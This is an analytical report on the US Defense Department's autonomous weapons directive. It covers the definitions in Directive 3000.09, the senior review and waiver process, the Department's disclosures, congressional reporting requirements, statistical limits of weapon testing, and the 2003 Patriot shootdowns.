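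None of these explanations excludes vehicles with crews. The most natural reading is that a piloted aircraft or a crewed boat is a materiel target, even though destroying it will probably kill the people aboard. The limit to equipment prevents an exempt weapon from searching for human beings as such, but the gun on the uncrewed vessel could fire on a crewed speedboat without any senior official having approved the design. The law of war and the rules of engagement would still govern the shot.

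### When a modified weapon needs a fresh review

If officials have already approved an autonomous weapon, a modified version needs a new review only when it differs substantially from the original. The directive lists the features to compare:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures that its users expect from an enemy

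A difference in one of these must also be large enough to put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved". If so, the modified weapon must go through both stages of review. Scharre considers this provision particularly consequential.

The directive does not define "substantially" or set a threshold for it, such as an error rate. Suppose officials have approved a drone that hunts tracked missile launchers in open desert. Retraining it with more images so that it recognizes the same launchers in rain would probably stay within the approval. Retraining it to attack supply trucks probably would not, because military trucks look much more like civilian vehicles than launchers do, and the danger to bystanders changes. Retraining it to attack a new model of launcher falls somewhere in between.

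The answer also depends on how broadly the officials wrote the first approval. If they approved attacks on "enemy military vehicles", that approval might already cover the trucks. A service that expects to change its weapon frequently may therefore request broad wording, which officials may refuse if they want to review later changes.

Small changes can also add up. The directive requires tests that confirm developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data, so the Department expects frequent updates. After twenty updates, a drone might behave quite differently from the one officials approved, even if no single update made much difference. Because the directive requires a comparison with the approved weapon, someone would have to compare each new version with that weapon, not just with the previous version.

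The "substantially" test applies only if someone has reviewed the original weapon. If a software update lets an ordinary remotely piloted drone find and attack tanks by itself, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon without an approval. It then needs a full senior review, however small the update, unless an exemption applies.

Commanders can change how they use a weapon without modifying it, for example by sending a drone approved for the desert into a city. The modification rule therefore fits this case poorly, but the move could still breach the commanders' duty to use weapons in keeping with their approval, testing and training.

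### What "intended" does to the boundary

The semi-autonomous exemption covers the largest range of weapons and applies to any weapon that has no modes in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The directive does not specify whose intention counts. In practice, the service's plans for using the weapon will mainly determine the answer.

Some weapons are easy to classify. According to Just Security, operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, until the final dive. It could keep pursuing a target after the radio link failed, but a person had already selected that target.

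The Altius drone is harder to classify, since it can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone but leaves the decision to attack to an operator. Scharre reads the 2023 text to mean that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review, even if it also has semi-autonomous ones. But a program office could reply that an ability nobody plans to use is not a mode in which the drone is "intended" to function. That reply would be weak if the operator's console had a switch for autonomous attack, and stronger if using the ability required new software.

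Scharre and Horowitz give a good reason to consider how people use a weapon as well as what its sensors can do. They compare two weapons that destroy radars. Harpy has a range of 500 kilometers and a top speed of 185 kilometers per hour, so it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours and search a wide area. The American HARM missile has a range of 90 kilometers and a speed of more than 1,200 kilometers per hour, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. Their software for recognizing radars may be equally sophisticated, but a crew has to know of a particular radar before firing a HARM, because otherwise the missile will probably run out of fuel without finding one.

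In this example, the HARM's physical limits support the claim about intention. Outsiders need not trust the Air Force's description of how pilots use the missile, because sending it to search for radars would waste it. The argument weakens as missiles gain range and better seekers, because a crew could then usefully launch one without knowing exactly where its target was.

In the same paper, Scharre and Horowitz proposed new definitions of both categories. An autonomous weapon would be one "intended" to select and engage specific targets that no human had decided on, whereas the directive's definition covers any weapon that "can" do so. Their wording would prevent a weapon from meeting both definitions, but it would also make both depend on intent. The 2023 text kept "can" in the definition of an autonomous weapon.

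### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The best-known dispute over this boundary concerns a missile that Lockheed Martin developed for the Air Force and Navy. In fall 2013, a B-1 bomber launched one off the coast of Southern California. The pilots directed the missile at first, but halfway through the flight it cut its link to them, according to *Fearing Bombs That Can Pick Whom to Kill* (Markoff, 2014). It then chose among three ships and hit a 260-foot unmanned freighter.

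The Pentagon designated the missile semi-autonomous, so it needed no senior review. Officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and Lockheed declined to explain how the missile selects targets because that information was classified. Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 directive, said, "It's valid to ask if this crosses the line," in the version of the article printed by India's Deccan Herald.

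Mark Gubrud, a physicist who campaigns for controls on such weapons, thought it clearly did. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) argued that the semi-autonomous category gave weapons like this one "a green light". The 2012 text let them do everything except select the target, so a crew could select a target and then send the weapon to find and attack it. The directive also left open whether an operator could select a target by name, type, location or behavior. He feared that the answers would become more permissive as the technology improved.

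Gubrud drew his description of the missile from a Lockheed promotional video. In it, the missile steers around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, picks out one ship among several and plans its final approach, all without contact with a person. He argued that this involves a real decision. The missile's computers compare radar and infrared signals with stored data and calculate how well an unknown ship matches. Engineers can set a high threshold for an attack, but if they required complete certainty, the missile would never attack. The operator has chosen a target in the abstract, and the software must decide whether a particular ship is that target.

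Gubrud would instead call a weapon autonomous whenever it completes an engagement without further human intervention. If it attacks the ship its operator intended, that shows only that it has not malfunctioned. He accepted that this definition would cover many existing homing missiles. A treaty could list and limit those that states wished to keep, while banning hunter-killer weapons such as the anti-ship missile.

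Scharre and Horowitz had answered an earlier version of Gubrud's argument two months before. Homing weapons go back to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War, which ran straight for 400 meters and then steered toward the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it. Scharre and Horowitz argued that if the torpedo's seeker counted as "selecting" the target, autonomous weapons would have existed for about seventy years and the debate would be "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that the debate was about future weapons.

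The reply from Scharre and Horowitz works well for the torpedo, but less well for a missile designed to fly hundreds of miles. Suppose a missile takes half an hour to reach a flotilla moving at 30 knots. By then the ships could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of their last known position, a circle of about 700 square nautical miles that may also contain merchant ships. The missile has to search and tell warships from other vessels. Scharre and Horowitz themselves counted the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s among loitering munitions, which select their own targets.

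Under the 2023 text, the same anti-ship missile could be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how the operator chooses the target. If the operator selects one particular flotilla and the missile picks a ship within it, the use is semi-autonomous, because the text gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. If the operator enters a class of warship and a stretch of sea, the use is autonomous. Gubrud is therefore right that the semi-autonomous category can exempt a weapon that can search for its own targets, but wrong to suppose that any human choice of target would be enough under the current wording, since choosing a type of target no longer counts.

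Scharre and Horowitz's warning about covering too many existing weapons also matters less here than in the debate over a treaty. Under the directive, a broad definition would only require officials to review new missiles, not outlaw useful ones as a ban would. The Department could exempt short-range homing missiles by name and still send long-range searching missiles to the officials. This would take time and paperwork, but whether a weapon was reviewed would depend less on what its program office reported about its intentions.

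### The 2026 proposals

The order to update the directive in June 2026 prompted new proposals for its definitions. In his Just Security analysis, Noah Tan recommends clarifying the existing categories while keeping their basic structure. He wants the Department to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, so that commanders know what a drone swarm may do if the tank formation it was sent to attack has scattered. He also wants it to specify which category each weapon belongs in, depending on how forces use it.

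This would help with the anti-ship missile too. For example, the rule might be that a flotilla stops counting as a specific target group once the missile can no longer distinguish it from other ships nearby. Tan does not propose such wording, but one reason he wants more precision is that he expects defense companies to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Clearer categories would make it harder for a company to call the same drone autonomous in its advertising and semi-autonomous when discussing review.

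Tan also asks the Department to consider AI that plans operations and proposes actions to commanders, because autonomy may come to reside more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes much further. Its *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system.

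Bondar and Mande start from the directive's definition, which concerns what a system does rather than what it is made of. They argue that people still apply it mainly to drones and munitions, while the important decisions are moving into the software that connects them. In Ukraine, drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and its Delta software combines reports from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and other sources. Bondar and Mande expect such software eventually to choose targets and assign weapons without a person in the loop. The Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which it uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal program in March 2026.

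Their proposed definition covers "any agent", whether in a munition or in the software that commands one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This is a smaller change than it first appears. Scharre and Horowitz wrote in 2015 that a weapon system includes the launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links as well as the munition. The 2023 text also defines an operator as a person, so if software chose a target and sent a drone to attack it, no operator would have selected the target and the drone would not qualify for the semi-autonomous exemption.

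The existing text therefore covers part of the problem, but only through the drone. The proposal would bring the targeting software under the directive's rules on design, testing and review, so officials would examine both the program that makes the choice and the drone that carries it out.

The proposal is less clear about software that recommends a target for a person to approve. Such software falls outside the proposed definition because it does not engage anything without further intervention. Yet Bondar and Mande also want the directive to cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include a program that only ranks targets. Under the narrower definition, the rules for today's recommendation software would stay largely the same. The broader wording would cover a lot of intelligence and planning software, and the Department would need new exemptions to keep the number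 of reviews manageable.

The rule on modifications would be difficult to apply under either version. Developers can change targeting software far more often than they change a missile, and after each update someone would have to decide whether the software still resembled what the officials had approved.

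## How does the senior review work, and how has it been used?

An autonomous weapon that fits none of the exemptions needs unanimous approval from three officials before formal development and again before fielding. Under the 2023 text, the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer, must approve it both times. Before development, the third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, the Department's chief technology officer. Before fielding, it is the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees the purchase and upkeep of weapons.

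No weapon went through the senior review in roughly the first ten years of the directive. Since 2023, the Department has declined to say whether any has.

### From prototype to fielding

If the Army wanted a drone that searches for enemy air defense radars and destroys them, it could build early prototypes and run field experiments without the signatures required by the senior review. In early 2023, even the most advanced American programs were still at that stage, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023). Its examples were the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone meant to fly with crewed fighters, and the Navy's Sea Hunter and Overlord uncrewed ships.

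The Army needs its first approval before it begins formal development. It sends a request to the Under Secretary for Policy, marked for the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz led in 2023. If the officials approve, engineers finish the design and test the drone. The Army then needs a second approval before any unit receives the drone for operations. The 2023 text sets no deadline for either decision and does not require the officials to publish their reasons.

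The Department of Defense defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, whatever the acquisition method, and expressly includes prototyping efforts. The Army therefore could not avoid the second approval by sending fifty prototype drones to a unit in combat and calling them experimental. It could fly the same drones in a large exercise without that approval, because exercises do not count as fielding.

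A weapon that the Department develops and then fields needs both reviews. If the Army instead bought a finished radar-hunting drone from a foreign company, there would be no American development to approve. The most natural reading is that only the fielding review would apply, so officials would first review the drone after the company had designed it.

### The working group

The 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support the reviewers. Its members represent these offices:

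- the three under secretaries who take part in the reviews
- the Department's General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who oversees testing under realistic combat conditions
- the Joint Staff's directorates for strategy, communications and force structure, and the Chairman's legal counsel

The Under Secretary for Policy appoints the chair and approves the group's charter. Members must be federal employees or active-duty service members, so contractors cannot serve. The military services have no seats of their own, although they are the most likely applicants.

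In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role*, Horowitz explained that the group gathers the information senior leaders need and will "essentially put the paper package together". It cannot approve or reject a weapon. If a service asks, the group advises on whether a weapon needs review and on problems the reviewers might raise. For example, it might warn the Army that the radar-hunting drone's test plan includes no civilian radars, so the Army could add some before applying.

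The 2012 process lacked this help. Scharre told Breaking Defense that the old text required a review but did not make clear whom to approach or how to start one. Zachary Kallenborn expected the new group to be useful because the issues are technical and vary widely between weapons, but he thought a lot would depend on who sat on it.

### What the officials must verify

The 2023 text has a list of seven points for each review. The two lists overlap but do not match exactly.

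| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes what commanders and operators need to exercise appropriate levels of judgment | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, tactics and training allow that judgment and lawful use |
| Limits on the engagement | The design keeps engagements within the time and area that users intend; otherwise the weapon stops or asks an operator | No separate point |
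| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets | No separate point |
| Safety and security | The design minimizes the probability and consequences of failures, including those caused by tampering or cyberattack | The safeguards are in place, and so is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
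| Test evidence | Plans exist to establish that the weapon is reliable, effective and suitable under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behavior |
| Training and doctrine | No separate point | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them to understand the weapon's limits |
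| Controls | No separate point | Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles | For weapons with AI, plans exist to ensure consistency with the Department's AI principles and strategy | Deployment and use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Legal review | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

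At the review before development, plans are enough to meet the requirements on testing and the AI principles, because the weapon is unfinished. The requirements on human judgment, engagement limits, non-targets and safety apply to the design itself, so a promise to add those features later would not meet them. For example, the Army would have to show that the drone's software ends its search after two hours and rejects radar signals that civilian equipment also emits.

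A drawing of the control screen might have satisfied the officials at the start, but before fielding the drone, the Army would need evidence that trained soldiers could use the real screen under realistic conditions. Tests would also need to have shown that engineers could quickly reprogram the drone to correct a fault, such as attacking weather radars.

The fielding list has no separate points on engagement limits or risks to non-targets. This matters if engineers change the design after the first approval, for instance by extending the drone's search from two hours to six. The general rule on time and area still applies, and the officials could raise the change under the points on human judgment, testing or law. But the list doesn't specifically require them to check that the limits are still the ones they approved.

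Neither list contains a maximum error rate or a minimum number of trials. The amount of test evidence must be "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or outside interference. A small drone for use over open water would presumably need less evidence than a large missile for use near a city. The officials can therefore treat different weapons differently, but a service cannot know in advance exactly what will satisfy them.

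People who know the process disagree about how demanding it is. The think tank CSIS called it "incredibly rigorous" in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary published before the 2023 revision. Horowitz described it in 2025 as "a simple checklist" based on existing rules, which any weapon should be able to meet. A weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail the legal review, but the requirement to be lawful applies to every weapon.

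The lists support Horowitz's description of the requirements, most of which repeat duties found elsewhere in the directive or in other policies. The extra burden is having to convince three senior officials, none of whom works for the service that wants the weapon. Horowitz considers this useful because it reminds leaders to take another look at weapons that might "raise eyebrows" and may give troops more confidence in those weapons.

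Even familiar requirements can be hard to meet with a new technology. In his ChinaTalk interview, Horowitz said he found it hard to imagine weapons powered by large language models, the technology behind chatbots, passing the Pentagon's review. He pointed out that testers have no settled way yet to evaluate such models for safety-critical uses. If he is right, the requirement for test evidence could keep them out of autonomous weapons without any rule against them. This is a prediction, however, and the Department has not disclosed any case in which the officials refused a weapon.

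### The waiver

In "cases of urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive both approvals and the two lists of points. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may request a waiver, so a service needs to persuade only one of them. If two reviewers supported a weapon and the third objected, either supporter could ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review.

The directive does not define "urgent military need," limit how long a waiver can last, or require a review once the emergency has passed. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's significant loopholes.

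A waiver removes the check by senior officials that the weapon meets the directive's requirements on design, testing, legal review and lawful use. Those requirements and the rest of the directive still apply.

That check may matter most when a waiver is most likely. Suppose an enemy jams every radio link in a war zone, and the Navy wants to field, within three weeks, drones that can find ships on their own. The need would be real, but the Navy would have little time to test the drones, and officials outside the Navy might have good reason to examine the test results before sailors used them near merchant ships.

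### What the Department has disclosed

In March 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". According to Breaking Defense, this could mean either that no proposed weapon had the characteristics that trigger a review or that any that did had received a waiver. Human Rights Watch notes that the Congressional Research Service also reported that year that it knew of no weapon that had gone through the process.

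Horowitz gave a similar answer in 2022, soon after becoming the first director of the policy office that handles requests. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022), he confirmed that no part of the Department had yet triggered the full review. He still considered the policy a success so far because it had established a commitment to human judgment and responsible behavior.

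Officials' answers changed around the time of the 2023 revision. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said that when campaigners asked how the Department had used the process, officials replied that they could not comment on specific weapons. Horowitz gave the same answer that summer, although he acknowledged "lots of conversations" about different systems. In September, a spokesperson again declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

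A senior Department expert on autonomy and AI went further at a defense technology conference in August 2023, telling a reporter, "We have started that process," but adding that the details were "not unclassified". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports the remark without naming the official. The remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered review, but the official might have meant only that the new working group had begun its work. The official also said that people were putting the rigor of the new text into practice.

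The timing drew attention to Replicator, a program that Deputy Secretary Hicks launched in 2023 to field thousands of inexpensive drones within two years. Frank Bajak of the Associated Press wrote that it might speed up decisions about lethal autonomy (*Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, 2023). Hicks said that Replicator systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. That is correct under the directive's definitions, since a drone can be unarmed or semi-autonomous, but it does not rule out autonomous weapons within the program. Because the spokesperson refused to discuss any system, it remained unclear whether the program included them.

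Pentagon officials were still "tight-lipped" about reviews and their outcomes in December 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024). In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) reported that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing or had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

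NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Department official as saying in June 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the Department uses autonomous capabilities. The statement is poor evidence about what officials have approved. Taken literally, it would mean that the United States had never used an autonomous weapon, but the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, and Phalanx guns have long been able to engage missiles automatically.

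In July 2026, Just Security concluded from a natural reading of the directive that the American military does not currently authorize offensive, fully autonomous weapons. It added that no reports contradicted this, but the Department had not directly denied deploying such weapons. The directive alone cannot support the conclusion, because it allows officials to approve them and does not record whether they have.

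The number of weapons that might need review could grow quickly. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced Replicator, started in late 2025 with $225 million. The administration requested about $54 billion for it for fiscal 2027, according to CSIS. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary who helps decide whether weapons may enter formal development, said the policy "absolutely needs updating". Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026) reports that he wanted the policy to account for different levels of risk. His examples of future autonomy ranged from clearing mines to intercepting hypersonic missiles from space.

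### What Congress has asked to know

Congress responded to the lack of information in the defense act for fiscal 2025. Under U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the Secretary of Defense must send the congressional defense committees an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons. Each report must list the weapons that:

- senior officials have approved for use under the directive, with dates
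- have received a waiver of the review, with dates
- are under review
- officials did not approve after reviewing them

The first report was due by 31 December 2025 and had to cover all earlier periods the Secretary considered relevant, so it could show whether anything changed after Horowitz's 2022 statement. The second is due by 31 December 2026, and the requirement ends three years later.

The Department does not appear to have published the first report. The law requires it to deliver an unclassified report to the committees, with a classified annex if needed, but does not require it to publish the report. The Congressional Research Service's account, updated almost three months after the deadline, described the reporting duty but listed no approvals, refusals or waivers.

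Some of the law's wording is ambiguous. Section 1066 does not define "lethal autonomous weapon system", and the directive defines autonomous weapons without the word "lethal". The first list covers weapons approved "for use", which clearly includes approval for fielding but may not include approval for formal development. A drone that had passed the first review but was still years from completion might therefore appear on the list of weapons under review, or on no list.

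Congress sped up notice of waivers in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, which requires the Secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing one. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon or technology, and estimate how long the waiver will last. The directive itself has no rule on duration. Lawmakers would still learn of a waiver only after it took effect, possibly after the weapon's first use in combat.

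The same section extended the annual report to legal reviews, so the Department must now report waivers, reviews in progress and weapons that failed. The report could reveal a weapon that lawyers rejected before the three senior officials reached a decision. Both laws also apply to any later version of the directive, so reissuing it would not end the reporting duties.

Senator Ruben Gallego sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions on 12 June 2026, after the order to update the directive. Gallego (2026) warned that an update that disrupted rigorous reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. One of his questions was whether the Department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons fielded in or passing through their territory. About a week later, he told NOTUS that he had received no reply.

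That month, senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed a bill on the review and verification of autonomous weapons. The bill would also make it Department policy to maximize autonomy and AI (Coons and Reed, 2026), so its sponsors evidently consider review compatible with faster adoption. The Senate's draft of the next defense act would require reports to Congress on incidents involving autonomous weapons and on AI safety testing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the draft's path through Congress uncertain.

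### Why no reviews are visible

One explanation is that the review deterred people from proposing autonomous weapons. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned such weapons. He argues that such misunderstandings and fear of bureaucracy held programs back even after the revision. He blames the misunderstandings rather than the review itself, but either way, a program manager who expected a refusal would have had little reason to apply.

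Deterrence is most plausible before 2023, when the process was also unclear. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was probably meant as "a green light", since managers could now see what they had to do. If confusion had been the main obstacle, applications should have followed the revision, and the official's remark in August 2023 is consistent with that. But Horowitz does not name any weapon that a service abandoned because of the directive, and he had an interest in showing that the policy his office rewrote was not the obstacle.

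Services may also have designed weapons to qualify as semi-autonomous and so avoid the review. This is consistent with the reported use of Anduril's Altius, the Pentagon's decision to classify its long-range anti-ship missile as semi-autonomous, and the spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had been *required* to undergo review.

Showing that the review caused these choices is harder. Just Security attributes limits on autonomy partly to technical weaknesses, such as vulnerability to hacking and unexpected interactions with the environment. A commander who does not trust a drone's software will want an operator to approve its targets whether or not this avoids a review. If the prospect of review persuades engineers to keep that approval step, the directive has influenced the weapon without anyone reviewing it. This would be a substantial restraint if removing the step required rebuilding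 the drone rather than just changing a setting.

Many weapons may not have reached the point of needing a review. The programs that Breaking Defense listed in 2023 were still experimental, and CSIS wrote in July 2026 that no country had fielded drones that were fully autonomous from planning a route to choosing how to strike, though Russia had come closest. But technical difficulty cannot explain the whole record. Israel's Harpy was searching for radars by the early 1990s, so the United States could have proposed a similar weapon for review at any time after 2012. It must have chosen not to, whether because of the directive, military doctrine or satisfaction with missiles such as HARM.

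The remaining possibility is that officials have reviewed weapons in secret. This does not fit the period up to 2022 unless the Department's statements were wrong. It is more plausible afterward, because officials had said that the number of reviews was zero and then stopped giving one. They may have stopped because the number was no longer zero, or because the Department had decided to say less about all its weapons. The unnamed official's remark makes the first explanation somewhat more likely.

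Reports of new weapons do not show whether those weapons have gone through the review. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a Carnegie Endowment podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the journalist Katrina Manson discusses fully autonomous weapons that are already being tested. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis. Such weapons could have passed the development review or could still be early prototypes that do not need it, and neither case would breach the directive.

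The annual reports to Congress could show whether officials have used the review in secret, because the lists would include approvals and refusals. They would help much less in distinguishing deterrence from avoidance by design, since both would leave the lists empty. The records that programs must keep when they decide a weapon is exempt would be better evidence, but Section 1066 does not require the Department to include them in the reports. If those records described many drones that could choose their own targets but were restricted to targets an operator had selected, avoidance would look more likely.

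## What must testing show?

Weapons exempt from senior review must still be tested. Under the 2023 text of Directive 3000.09, the same testing requirements apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of a program's acquisition route or whether the Pentagon's operational test office oversees it. The requirements for a homing missile exempt from senior review are therefore the same as those for a drone that finds its own targets, although the drone is usually much harder to test.

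Verification checks that a weapon meets its specification, and validation checks that the specification suits the weapon's purpose. If a specification requires a drone to classify 95 percent of radar signals correctly, engineers can verify that it does. To validate the specification, they must ask whether 95 percent is accurate enough for using the drone near a civilian airport. The directive also requires developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults in the design, and operational testing, in which troops use the weapon under realistic conditions.

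### Testing before and after fielding

The Department of Defense requires "sufficient confidence" that each weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testing against a scripted target would not provide that confidence. Suppose the Army tests a radar-hunting drone against a team playing the enemy. In the first trial, the team leaves its radar on. By the third, it switches the radar on for only ten seconds at a time and has parked a decoy beside a clinic. The Army learns more from the third trial than the first, because an enemy who has already faced the drone will behave much as the team did in the third.

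The tests must also cover the limit on time and area, including whether a weapon that cannot finish in time stops or requests input from an operator. Testers could check this by hiding the target until the drone's two hours run out, or by jamming satellite navigation so that the drone cannot determine whether it has crossed its boundary. If they also jam the radio, the drone cannot reach an operator and has to stop.

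The directive also requires analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which is behavior nobody designed that arises when parts of a system interact with one another or with their surroundings. For example, two drones might each treat the other's turn as a sign of a target and circle an empty field until they run out of fuel. Testers cannot list such behavior in advance, so they have to run many varied trials and look for anything odd. Some may appear only when opposing systems react to each other, which is hard to reproduce on a test range.

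The directive does not cover cyber weapons, but it requires repeated cyber tests of physical ones. Testers might try to take over the drone's control link or plant false radar signatures in its target library. If a weapon uses AI, they must also show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the test depends on what the program office asked for. If the office asked only for reliable recognition in clear weather, it could meet this duty without flying the drone in a sandstorm. Any sandstorm test would then have to come under the general duty to test in realistic conditions.

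Testing continues after the first round of operational tests. When developers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using simulation and other automated tools where feasible. They must also look for new "operating states". A drone's states might be searching, tracking, attacking and returning to base, and its "state transition matrix" shows which can lead to which. If an update let the drone go straight from searching to attacking without waiting for confirmation, the matrix would change. The test office could then require new operational tests of the whole system.

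Retraining a drone's recognition software may leave its state transition matrix unchanged. The drone still goes from searching to tracking to attacking, but different objects now trigger each step. Testers who check only for new states could miss the change that matters most to people on the ground. The broader duty to recheck safety features should lead them to catch it, provided they treat the ability to reject civilian objects as one of those features.

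The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for more tests. For example, a new airport radar whose signal resembles a military radar's would call for more tests, even if the drone's software had stayed the same.

This retesting takes time, but the directive also requires proof that developers can reprogram AI quickly on new data. The two requirements conflict in wartime. If an enemy changes its radar signals on Monday, the Army will want new software by Wednesday, leaving testers one day to check whether the fix has made the drone worse at something else. The 2023 text does not specify how much retesting a commander may skip to save time.

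### Failure and "acceptable levels"

The 2023 glossary defines failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or a system's inability "to perform as intended or designed". The word "perceived" means that the definition also covers cases in which a system works but people think it does not. For example, an operator's mistaken belief that a drone has lost its link can count as a failure.

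The directive repeatedly requires designers to "minimize" the probability and consequences of failures. Under the glossary's definition, they have to reduce the risk of unintended engagements only "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which is a weaker requirement than the ordinary meaning of "minimize". They do not have to seek the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". This is sensible as far as it goes, since a weapon that never fires has no military use.

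The directive sets no numerical threshold for acceptable risk or reliability. It has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", so in 2023 the Department treated these thresholds as still to be worked out. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon other than its AI. For the AI, the directive calls for testable requirements that put the Department's ethical principles and AI strategy into practice, which are harder to turn into a pass mark.

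A program's performance requirements may include a numerical standard for test results, but the directive does not expressly require one. Officials can therefore see the results before deciding what counts as acceptable. A single standard for every weapon would make little sense because the danger to bystanders varies so much, but the Department could set one for each class of weapon or require every program to state its own before testing begins.

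### What 300 successful tests can prove

Suppose the Army runs 300 test engagements with its drone, and the drone makes no mistakes. Call its true failure rate *p*. If the engagements are independent of one another, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.01

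A drone that fails in 1 percent of engagements would still get through all 300 tests without a mistake about one time in twenty. The tests therefore cannot confidently rule out that failure rate, which would mean about ten failures in 1,000 similar engagements. Ten is roughly the highest number that is plausible given the test results, and the true number may be far lower.

When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. By that rule, the Army would need about 3,000 engagements without a failure to support a bound of one in 1,000, and about 30,000 for one in 10,000. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

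The bound also holds only where use resembles the tests. If the Army flew 250 of its 300 trials over desert and 50 near a town, only those 50 are evidence about towns, and the upper bound there is almost 6 percent. An enemy will also look for conditions in which the drone does badly and create them, so engagements in war are not a random sample of the engagements on the test range. They are also not always independent, because a hundred drones with the same software can all make the same mistake at once.

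Live tests on this scale are impractical for most weapons. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) describes live operational testing across all combat scenarios as "simply not feasible". The office uses statistical methods to choose the most informative trials and simulation to cover more situations. It also wants testers to compare the simulation's predictions with physical tests throughout. Without that comparison, 30,000 simulated engagements would tightly bound a drone's failure rate only within the simulation, which is limited to the decoys and weather its programmers anticipated.

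### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Two shootdowns during the invasion of Iraq show that the people supervising a weapon don't always catch its rare failures. Patriot batteries could engage targets automatically, but their crews could watch and intervene. In March 2003, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. In April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

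The British board of inquiry found that Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad enough for a descending jet to match them. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, did not register with the battery, probably because of a fault on the aircraft. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew could not easily check with other units. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defense.

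In the Hornet's case, the system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that a commander told the crew to bring their launchers to ready in preparation for firing. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Several faults contributed to each death. The automation misclassified what the radar detected, and neither the crews' displays nor their training gave them much reason to doubt it. A Defense Science Board task force later concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. A test of the software alone might have found the broad classification rule. To find the other faults, testers would have had to put an ordinary crew in front of the real display, cut its communications, and send a friendly aircraft with a broken identification signal toward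 it.

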